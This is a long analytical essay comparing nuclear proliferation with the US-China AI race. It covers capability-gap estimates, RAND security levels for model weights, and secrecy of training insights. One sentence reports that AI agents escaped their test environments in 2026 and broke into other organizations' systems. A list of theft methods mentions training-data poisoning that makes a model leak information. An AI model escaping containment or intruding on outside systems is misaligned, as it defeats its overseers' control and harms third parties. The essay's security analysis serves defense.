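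Iraq is his clearest example. Saddam Hussein spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and got only tiny quantities of slightly enriched uranium. The scientists were enthusiastic at first, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the leadership's distrust and bullying demoralized them. The program also came to depend on foreign suppliers who exploited it. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to make a single bomb within months, using highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had already supplied as reactor fuel, but it made almost no progress.

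China looks like a counterexample, since its bomb project finished three years ahead of schedule under Mao, whose government was as intrusive as any. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise ahead of political loyalty and protected his scientists from Mao. They finished in 1964, two years before the Cultural Revolution began. China's nuclear submarine project was still under way at that point, and many of its scientists ended up working on farms.

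Hymans rejects the idea that later programs slowed simply because they lacked money, since the countries that failed had a higher average income per person at the start than those that succeeded. He also doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, explains most of the slowdown. Nearly everyone agrees that its inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, and the IAEA knew nothing of Iraq's large secret program until the Gulf War exposed it.

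These replies are reasonable, but his own theory is difficult to test, because it is easy to find good or bad management in a program once you know whether it succeeded. The Soviet program also fits the theory poorly. Hymans counts it among those that respected their scientists, yet Beria threatened its engineers with prison. Montgomery cites later research that supports the general idea, including a statistical study by Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, which found that dictatorships built around one person seek the bomb more often than other governments. Montgomery links the poor success of such regimes to poor governance. Bad management is therefore a plausible cause of many failures, though we can't tell from 17 cases how many years of delay it caused.

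Hymans and Kemp both think the main remaining technical obstacle is a state's ability to organize research, though Hymans says the bomb has become harder to get and Kemp says the technology has become easier. Kemp adds that controls can make this weakness worse, because a badly run program has more trouble replacing whatever it can't buy. If so, secrecy and denial delay weak rivals much longer than strong ones. That makes them less promising against China, which built the bomb in nine years when it was poor and isolated and has far more industry and trained scientists now.

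### Countries that chose to stop

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Fifty years later there were nine. Many countries could have built the bomb and decided not to, so the difference is not all due to secrecy, or even to export controls.

Montgomery thinks that a lack of strong motives kept Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploratory work, and that it also held back Brazil and Argentina, which went somewhat further. Kemp found that most countries with centrifuges were content to know they could make a bomb if they ever needed one. They had good economic and military ties with the United States and did not want to risk them for a weapon they had no pressing use for. Hymans adds that nuclear weapons are useless for almost all military purposes, so a country seeking them now looks paranoid instead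 of prudent.

Choice also explains some of the six failures. South Korea stopped under pressure from the United States, which guaranteed its security, and Brazil's leaders had no clear reason to continue. In Iraq and Syria, however, foreign armed forces attacked the facilities. Yugoslavia is an intermediate case. Its president, Tito, ordered a bomb in 1974, but many of the scientists he needed had trained in Western laboratories. Thousands of scientists and engineers moved abroad, and the physicist Ivan Supek became a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons. Hymans uses Supek's example to argue that openness can slow the spread of the bomb by giving foreign scientists better things to do, although Khan had exploited the same openness.

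The NPT let countries promise each other restraint and have inspectors check it. Jenkins counts only nine countries known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining. He writes that all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a bomb. He must be leaving out North Korea, which joined the treaty, withdrew in 2003 and went on to build a bomb. Even with North Korea included, most of these countries gave up at a time when the basic science had been public for decades.

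## How long do leads in AI last?

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted 49 months. No AI model has stayed ahead for nearly that long. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest leader, OpenAI's o1, topped it for a little over three months.

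A country can lead for longer than any of its models, because the next leading model may come from another of its companies. Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models around the end of 2025 and found that every leading model since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The United States had therefore led for about three years, but China was never much more than a year behind.

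### Months, points and percentages

The index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. To express the gap in months, Epoch takes the best Chinese model on a given day and finds how long ago the leading American model scored no higher, ignoring differences of up to one point. From 2023 to 2025 the gap varied between 4 and 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

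The gap in points measures how much better the leader's models are. The figures below come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP. SCSP estimated the first three by eye from one of Epoch AI's charts. The last is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 163, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 158. The months are a rough conversion based on Epoch's finding that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

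| Date | Gap in points | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 | No reliable conversion |
| January 2025 | 3 | 3 months |
| November 2025 | 9 | 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | 5 | 4 months |

A single release can change these numbers a lot. On Epoch's scores, the gap was about five points in early November 2025 and grew to nine when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's page gave Fable 5 a score of 161, with a range of 158 to 169, so a five-point gap is smaller than the uncertainty in one model's score.

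The gap in points can even shrink while the lag in months grows. Epoch's data start in January 2023, so the lag it measured could not have exceeded nine months in September 2023, when the gap was 26 points. By May 2024 the lag had grown to 14 months, but the gap in points must have been much smaller, since a Chinese model had just passed GPT-4. GPT-4 had been a very large jump, and the lag grew by a month every month while Chinese developers worked to match it.

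The two measures disagreed again in 2026. Epoch AI found that from January to May the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months. The likeliest reason is that the leaders had sped up, from 153 points in November to 161 in April. (This compares open models with closed ones, but nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones closed.)

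Other analysts measure the gap as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 percent behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. A percentage doesn't show how long catching up would take, and it can shrink simply because a test has become too easy. Suppose the leader improves from 80 to 95 out of 100 on some test and the follower from 70 to 90. The gap falls from 12.5 percent to about 5, but the follower goes from making one and a half times as many mistakes as the leader to making twice as many.

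### Why the estimates for 2026 disagree

During 2026, estimates of the Chinese lag ranged from a few weeks to nine months:

- enraged_camel, in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a forum thread, passed on an estimate of about eight months.
- Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which uses data from April, put the gap at two to three months.
- In July, analysts thought Kimi K3 could cut the gap to weeks, as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought K3 had overturned a conventional estimate of six to eight months.
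- In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months, which is a warning about where the gap may go as well as an estimate.

Some of this variation is real, because the two countries release models at different times. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, with three American models. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, on 30 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot. It beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, on only 12. These dates suggest that K3 was less than two months behind Opus 4.8. They don't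 show how far it was behind Fable 5, because it had not yet caught up with that model.

Analysts also include different Chinese models in their comparisons. One reader of the forum thread objected that the eight-month estimate seemed to omit GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Including them would probably change the estimate little, because Epoch scored both less than two points above the model DeepSeek released the same month, a difference equivalent to less than two months.

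The apparent size of a lead depends on the test. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top a ranking of web page code in which people vote for the results they prefer. But it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, and The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* describes it as far behind on that test.

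Developers can also tune models to do well on published benchmarks, sometimes by accident, when the questions end up in the training data. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, gleech suggests that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks, citing a model called Yi whose score fell by eight points on new questions.

Between July and September, Kimi K3's distance from the top model tripled in the scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. About half of the increase came from a change of tests and the rest from new models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put K3 three points behind Fable 5. By September it had changed its tests, and The Code/X Archive's copy of the new results shows the same two models six points apart, at 44 and 50. Two newer American models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53, nine points ahead of K3.

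The company changed its tests again in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that as of December 6, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47. It had ranked fourth under the previous version. 祁 thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can do long, difficult work, which now distinguishes the best models. If so, the older tests understated the American lead.

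EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a smaller deficit of 11 to 12 points, perhaps from the earlier version. It also reports that K3.1 Pro took only 93 days to match an American model on a different index. A follower can match earlier models quickly and still be far behind current ones.

Public release dates leave out the models that companies keep to themselves. The first post in an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, argued that the gap was under two months because Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, narrowly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. (The releases were actually nearly two and a half months apart, on February 5 and April 20.) A reply pointed out that Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple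 of weeks of finishing it. Counting Mythos, the commenter put the real gap at about six months.

A lag of four to nine months seems a reasonable estimate for released models in late 2026. The gap is probably at least near the upper end of that range for long and unfamiliar tasks, and for American companies' unreleased models.

### What the gap would be without American help

The measured gap reflects everything Chinese developers currently get from the United States, so it doesn't show how they would do alone. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, published on December 1, 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that this matters for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing frontier AI research to leave more time for safety and security. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown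 part, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which comes from:

- smuggled chips
- distillation of American models
- practice tasks for reinforcement learning, bought from suppliers
- spies, and staff returning from American companies
- the use of American models to help with research

If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up, but would then have no better models to learn from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is six months behind and would progress at half its present speed on its own. If American research stopped for a year, China might catch up after six months and gain a lead of only three months' worth of progress in the remaining six. If it did not depend on American inputs, it would get six months ahead. Cutting off those inputs while American research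 continued would instead widen the American lead.

mtslive, in *America First*, makes a similar point about overtaking. If Chinese companies mostly follow American ones, keeping up does not show that they could take the lead. But mtslive attributes this picture partly to the heads of American AI companies, who have an interest in presenting Chinese success as copying.

The evidence on how dependent China is is mixed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global coding ranking in June 2026. Either Zhipu is very efficient or it had help, and SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores are not enough to tell which. 祁 gives Chinese companies much of the credit, citing their better algorithms, model designs and training methods.

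Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) contains one of the few attempts to estimate how much American help shortens China's lag. It describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy, in which smuggled chips and stolen advances keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. The help would therefore shorten the gap by roughly three years. That figure is a guess, and the gap Epoch measured was already shorter than one year. The estimate also combines chips with stolen ideas, so secrecy alone could not add three years to the lead.

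Late 2026 may provide better evidence of whether Chinese models depended on American ones. 祁 writes that American companies are trying to stop their capabilities from spreading, and Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons China may fall behind. If Chinese models now lose ground, that would suggest they did depend on American ones. This would be hard to prove, though, because the tests have changed, export controls still apply, and AI may also be speeding up American research.

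### Could a few months be decisive?

A short lead becomes more valuable when research speeds up. If AI makes progress *g* times faster, a developer with a lead of *L* months can do work that would have taken *gL* months at the old pace before its rival reaches the point where the speedup began. Aschenbrenner expected a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, which would make *g* about 10. A four-month lead would then be worth 40 months. On Epoch's index, 40 months of progress at the recent pace is about 47 points, more than the roughly 35 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

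But the rival would start accelerating four months later. If it sped up just as much, it would stay four months behind, and the leader would have to use its temporary superiority to do something the rival could not reverse. The gap would keep growing only if the leader remained faster.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that an American lead might last because American companies together have about nine times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, and can use it to run more experiments and more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The gain in speed is roughly the square root of the ratio in computing power, because research is hard to divide among more workers. At that rate,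 the American company's lead would grow each year by almost eleven months of its rival's work, which is more than the current gap.

American companies already had more computing power from 2023 to mid-2026, but the gap did not grow like that then. Parrack expects the computing advantage to matter more from now on, since chips can increasingly replace human researchers. 祁 suspects that self-improving AI is already helping American companies pull away, but the December scores are weak evidence because the tests had just changed. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert discussed the same questions, and both stressed how uncertain they were.

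The Asia Society analysis argues that no lead would be decisive, because AGI would keep evolving and competitors would replicate it, as the Soviet Union replicated the bomb within four years. Four years would be an extremely long lead in AI, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. The past few years support the argument better, since rivals caught up with each new model within months.

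A lead of months is also easy to lose. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release delayed the company by weeks to months. Another such setback could erase a four-month lead.

At the 1.9-fold speedup METR estimated for Anthropic in October, a lead of four to nine months is worth about eight to seventeen months of progress at the old pace. That is probably too little to be decisive, and most of that range falls short of the one to two years Aschenbrenner wanted for safety alone. A tenfold speedup could make the lead decisive, provided the rival could not copy the models doing the research. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing weights or algorithmic secrets, and faster research would make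 each theft more valuable.

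## Can model weights be kept from a hostile state?

Model weights are the most valuable thing a rival could steal from an AI company, because a stolen model works at once. They are also the easiest of the company's important secrets to guard. According to RAND, the weights of a leading model already took up terabytes in 2024, which makes the file slow to copy and hard to move unnoticed. A company can keep every copy on servers it knows about. Most people who use the model need only its answers, so they can use software that doesn't let them read the file. The model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more staff need to know it.

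By 2024, the weights of at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. RAND cites leaks from Meta and from the French company Mistral.

### What each security level is meant to stop

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights. The table groups these attacks by type, with examples of the defenses RAND recommends.

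| Type of attack | Number | Examples of defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized software | 4 | Fast updates, and only approved programs near the weights |
| Stolen or misused logins | 4 | Hardware security keys, and as few permissions as possible |
| Flaws in the access-control system | 4 | Independent layers of security, and outside testing |
| Routes around the access controls | 3 | Few copies of the weights, all on monitored systems |
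| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Screening inputs and outputs, and limiting queries |
| Reaching isolated networks and intercepting signals | 3 | Shielding, and hardware limits on communication |
| Physical access | 7 | Guards, entry logs, and sweeps for hidden devices |
| Suppliers | 3 | Security reviews, and very few trusted suppliers |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Monitoring, integrity tests, and approval by more than one person |

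A strong defense against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a weak defense against another, since a thief needs only one way in. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible for states but not for criminals, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

The five security levels correspond to five classes of attacker, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes in their scale for protecting algorithmic insights. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

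| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor logins and standard commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, and mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, and two independent layers of security |
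| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption while the model is running, and four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, and eight layers |

RAND defines its highest security level, SL5, more tentatively than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers its level covers, but an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

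States can also keep trying to steal the weights. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt on a company has an independent 2 percent chance of success. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

### The plan to reach SL5

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The following year *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, proposed a two-to-three-year national effort coordinated by the White House. Nevo argued that companies would not spend enough by themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and because a company that invests heavily in security may fall behind competitors that don't.

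The most expensive part of the proposal is a set of secure data centers. The government would begin with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch, then build full-scale ones for tens of billions of dollars. It would own the sites and run them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. Nevo wanted the tools ready in case they became necessary, and did not ask companies to use all of them immediately.

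A task force of security specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators has since begun writing the requirements. In March 2026 its leaders published a first draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare. The main ones are:

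- a network with no outside connections, for developing and training models and using them internally
- sealed "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single facility and running only tested, cryptographically signed code
- a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave
- buildings based on the standards for SCIFs, with shielding against stray electronic signals
- at least two fully vetted people present at all times
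- AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them

The speed limit works because the file is so large. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and data can leave at no more than 100 kilobytes a second, copying it out takes 231 days, even if every other defense has failed. The limit is sufficient if the theft would take longer than the model stays worth stealing. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits should be less disruptive for a model used only in research than for a product that serves millions of customers.

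Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers do not claim to protect against physical attack. Chip companies need years to add security features, so AI companies have to request them early. Training one model across several sites might become impractical, because large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted drives. Nobody has a reliable way to detect hidden attacks in the outside data that models learn from.

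Protecting model weights probably requires some government help. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet staff well enough without government information or new legal powers. Nevo also sees a need for government help with secure construction, warnings from intelligence agencies, and technology that protects hardware from tampering, as well as regular test attacks by the National Security Agency and the CIA. Commercial testers lack a state's tools, so they cannot imitate a top state operation.

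SL5 is therefore unlikely before 2028, even if the work stays on schedule. Any slowdown in research would be in addition to the tens of billions spent on data centers.

### Where the companies stand

Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its strongest models under its own standard, ASL-3, which it describes as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers," a description that excludes states. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, pointed out that the company had narrowed the standard about a week before announcing that the protections were in place. ASL-3 no longer had to stop employees who already had access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 in at least that respect.

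Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The company does not promise to meet that level on its own. METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup suggests that the threshold may be close, although the two figures have different baselines.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of the policy, explained the reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post. He saw no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing AI development or putting so much effort into security that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone, because competitors close behind would treat its pause as an opportunity.

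Anthropic's published roadmap shows some progress since then. In May 2026 the company was skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems cut off from outside networks, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype was built mainly to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it lacked matching physical security. A broader program to harden the company's systems has a target date of July 2027.

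Anthropic also thinks its models might fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that forecast and the task force's schedule are both right, the models most worth stealing will exist for at least a year before SL5 is available to protect them.

Other companies had promised less when Nevo compared them in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These promises may have changed since, and a company's actual security may be better than what it promises publicly.

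### Could SL5 stop a top-priority operation?

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the highest levels. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. At the other, some claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states.

Past breaches support the skeptics. American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program both invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The most capable attackers usually go undetected for years, so a company that sees no sign of an intrusion can't conclude that its defenses have worked. A state also reuses tools and access it has built up over decades, so one more operation may cost it far less than the defender expects.

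A model in daily commercial use is especially hard to defend because customers reach it over the internet. RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Karnofsky has similar doubts, though unlike RAND, his employer would be hurt by a slowdown.

Some past breaches are weaker evidence than they seem that a state could steal weights. The saboteurs of Iran's enrichment plant had to get a small program in, whereas a thief would have to get terabytes of weights out. The skeptics' case is also weaker for a model used only inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for companies close to automating AI research, which may earn more by using their best models for research than by serving customers with them. Such a model could stay on an isolated network until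 a better one replaced it.

SL5 could therefore plausibly protect an internal research model for a while, though nobody has tested this against a real top-priority operation. Once the company sells access to the model, it has to put copies in connected data centers, and a determined state would probably get one eventually.

### How long one theft helps a rival

The value of this security depends on how quickly a stolen model goes out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. With the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, effective computing power has grown about 15-fold a year. At that rate, the leader would be training models with ten times the stolen model's effective computing power after about ten months, or after about two months if algorithms improved ten times faster.

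A rival will mostly care whether the stolen model is better than the ones it can build itself. Suppose the rival is six months behind, which is within the range estimated earlier for China. If its own research runs at *r* times the old pace, its models will match the stolen one after

6/*r* months

The table compares the rival's deficit in three scenarios, measured in months of progress at the old pace. Fast progress means Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup. In the last row, the rival cannot automate its research until it steals a model that can. It then works 1.9 times more slowly than the leader because it has less computing power. The 1.9 figure follows Parrack's estimate for Chinese companies.

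| Scenario | Leader's pace | Rival's pace after the theft | Stolen model beats the rival's own for | Deficit six months later without the theft | Deficit six months later with the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Both sides have already automated research | 10 | 10 | 18 days | 6 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader has automated research | 10 | 5.3 | 5 weeks | 60 months | 34 months |

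When progress is slow, a theft gives the rival a better model for half a year, after which the rival is where it would have been without the theft. It could do a lot of damage in that time, for example by removing the model's safeguards and using it for cyberattacks. The rival might also gain a more lasting advantage, because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

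In the last scenario, the stolen model goes out of date within weeks, but the theft still cuts the rival's deficit by more than 40 percent because the rival has begun to automate its own research. The rival would need enough chips to run many copies, and it would still be falling behind. The effect could be smaller, because the leader's newer models would also be better at research. It could be larger, because the calculation includes only one theft. An intruder who stayed in the leader's systems could copy each new model as it appeared, so the rival would never be further behind than the time since its last copy.

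The comparison supports Aschenbrenner's view that weights become critical once a model can do AI research itself. Perfect security for today's weights would probably add little to the American lead. China's models are only four to nine months behind, and there is no public evidence that it has stolen the weights of a leading American model. If it has not, perfect security would not widen the gap.

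## Can the ideas behind AI models be kept secret?

A company can lock model weights away on a few servers, but not algorithmic insights, because researchers need those for their daily work. A single training technique may be recorded in code, a design document, and a chat thread, and remembered by everyone who worked on it. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they think companies can make insights much harder to steal, but isolating them completely may be impossible.

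The study draws on 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten answered in writing. Most worked in security, and RAND lists only one under AI research, so they were better placed to judge how secrets get out than how long an AI technique stays valuable. The study does not estimate how much harm losing any particular insight would do.

### What makes an idea hard to guard

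According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties determine how well a company can protect an insight: the insight's size, how many people need access to it, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two other properties affect how much a rival gains from it. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, and shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it.

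Two parts of the same advance can differ greatly in these properties, as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 show. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of such models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice. The table compares the concept with the training details on all six properties.

| Property | That reasoning models work | How to train one |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One sentence | Code, data and many small choices |
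| Access | Everyone, once the product is out | Researchers and engineers |
| Where it is stored | The product and its marketing | Code, documents and people's memories |
| Observability | Obvious at release | Mostly hidden |
| Transferability | Any developer can act on it | Needs adapting to each developer's models |
| Shelf life as a secret | Ends at release | A few months, in this case |

When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, every competitor learned that training a model to reason was worth paying for. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly proved that an atomic bomb worked but did not show anyone how to build one. OpenAI kept its training details private, but in January 2025 DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained R1 to reason. Any competitor could then start from DeepSeek's method, whether or not it matched OpenAI's.

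A company's most valuable insights may be among the hardest to guard. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, is one of the most important ideas in the field, yet it is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal, even if it is worth less.

### What RAND's levels require

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. They took 38 from the earlier study and added six:

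- former employees
- conversations designed to draw out secrets
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model leak information later

Most of the additions would be useless for stealing a file of several terabytes, but a photograph of a whiteboard may be enough to steal an idea.

The experts rated how feasible each method was for the five classes of attacker, and considered leaks through people highly feasible for all five, including amateurs. Other methods open to all five included exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems, which takes little skill because the company has already made a mistake.

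The main defense is compartmentalization, which becomes stricter at each insight security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company that has a secret recipe for training models much more cheaply. Dr. Chen, a researcher on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
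|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions | She opens the full recipe, as any employee could |
| ISL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Need-to-know sharing and exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with codenames, and no personal devices | A cleared colleague writes a sanitized summary, and the system logs the transfer |
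| ISL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and reviews of publications | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden fingerprint |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Isolated buildings, government-style clearances and no remote work | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she applies through an office, and the summary arrives on a drive |

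An attacker who steals one employee's password can read the recipe at ISL1, while at ISL5 even a spy on the staff can reach only one compartment. Companies could probably start on the first three levels now, but the top two need secure buildings and vetting programs that may take years to set up, perhaps with government help. The top two would also change how researchers work, and the experts disagreed sharply about whether that trade-off was worthwhile. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

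The levels measure protection against theft and leaks, but that protection doesn't stop a rival from learning an idea from a product or working it out independently.

A rival can get an idea from a publication, from a departing researcher, or by discovering it independently, and secrecy lasts only until the first of these happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a new technique which a rival would discover independently in six months, and which a departing researcher would take to the rival in eight. By not publishing, the company gains six months. Preventing the researcher from talking as well wouldn't extend this, because the rival would already have the technique.

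### Publication

A company can stop publishing its ideas more easily than it can stop them from spreading in other ways. Outsiders can't easily measure how much the leading companies have cut back, because they can't count the papers those companies hold back. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the companies had already stopped publishing their methods.

AI companies still publish a great deal about what their models can do. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. Three weeks later, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a note on how an internal model had found the result. The note gives the date and the amount of text the model produced, but not how Anthropic trained it. Competitors can therefore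 see what such a model achieves, much as they could with o1, but have to work out the training themselves.

The companies have also begun to withhold some results. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on two encryption-related algorithms, one a deliberately weakened version of a standard cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. When later findings concerned cryptography that protects the internet, the company kept its methods private.

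If several developers know a technique, it stays secret only as long as all of them keep it secret. An American company controls only what it publishes itself, and DeepSeek published its papers on V3 and R1 while American companies were becoming more secretive. Szilard's attempt to keep fission results out of print in 1939 failed for the same reason.

### Staff who leave

Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the researchers may not recognize which parts are secret. Like experienced bomb designers, they may also have practical skills that no stolen document would contain. The experts rated former employees as a risk that even the weakest attackers could exploit.

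The study's example is an American indictment from February 2025, in which prosecutors accused a Chinese national of uploading confidential technical information from the large American technology company where he worked, then leaving to start his own company. The case is better evidence that employees copy files than that they carry away ideas. Unlike an upload, remembering how a training run worked leaves no record for prosecutors to trace, so court cases probably miss most of what leaks through memory.

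The usual precautions are nondisclosure agreements and exit interviews that remind people of their obligations. These may discourage a researcher from describing a technique outright, but the researcher will still remember which experiments failed. Compartmentalization is more effective because it limits how much any one person knows when they leave.

### Talk and rumor

AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, at conferences and at parties, and a skilled questioner can take advantage of that. Even a rumor without technical details can be useful, as a dispute over a mathematical proof showed in September 2026.

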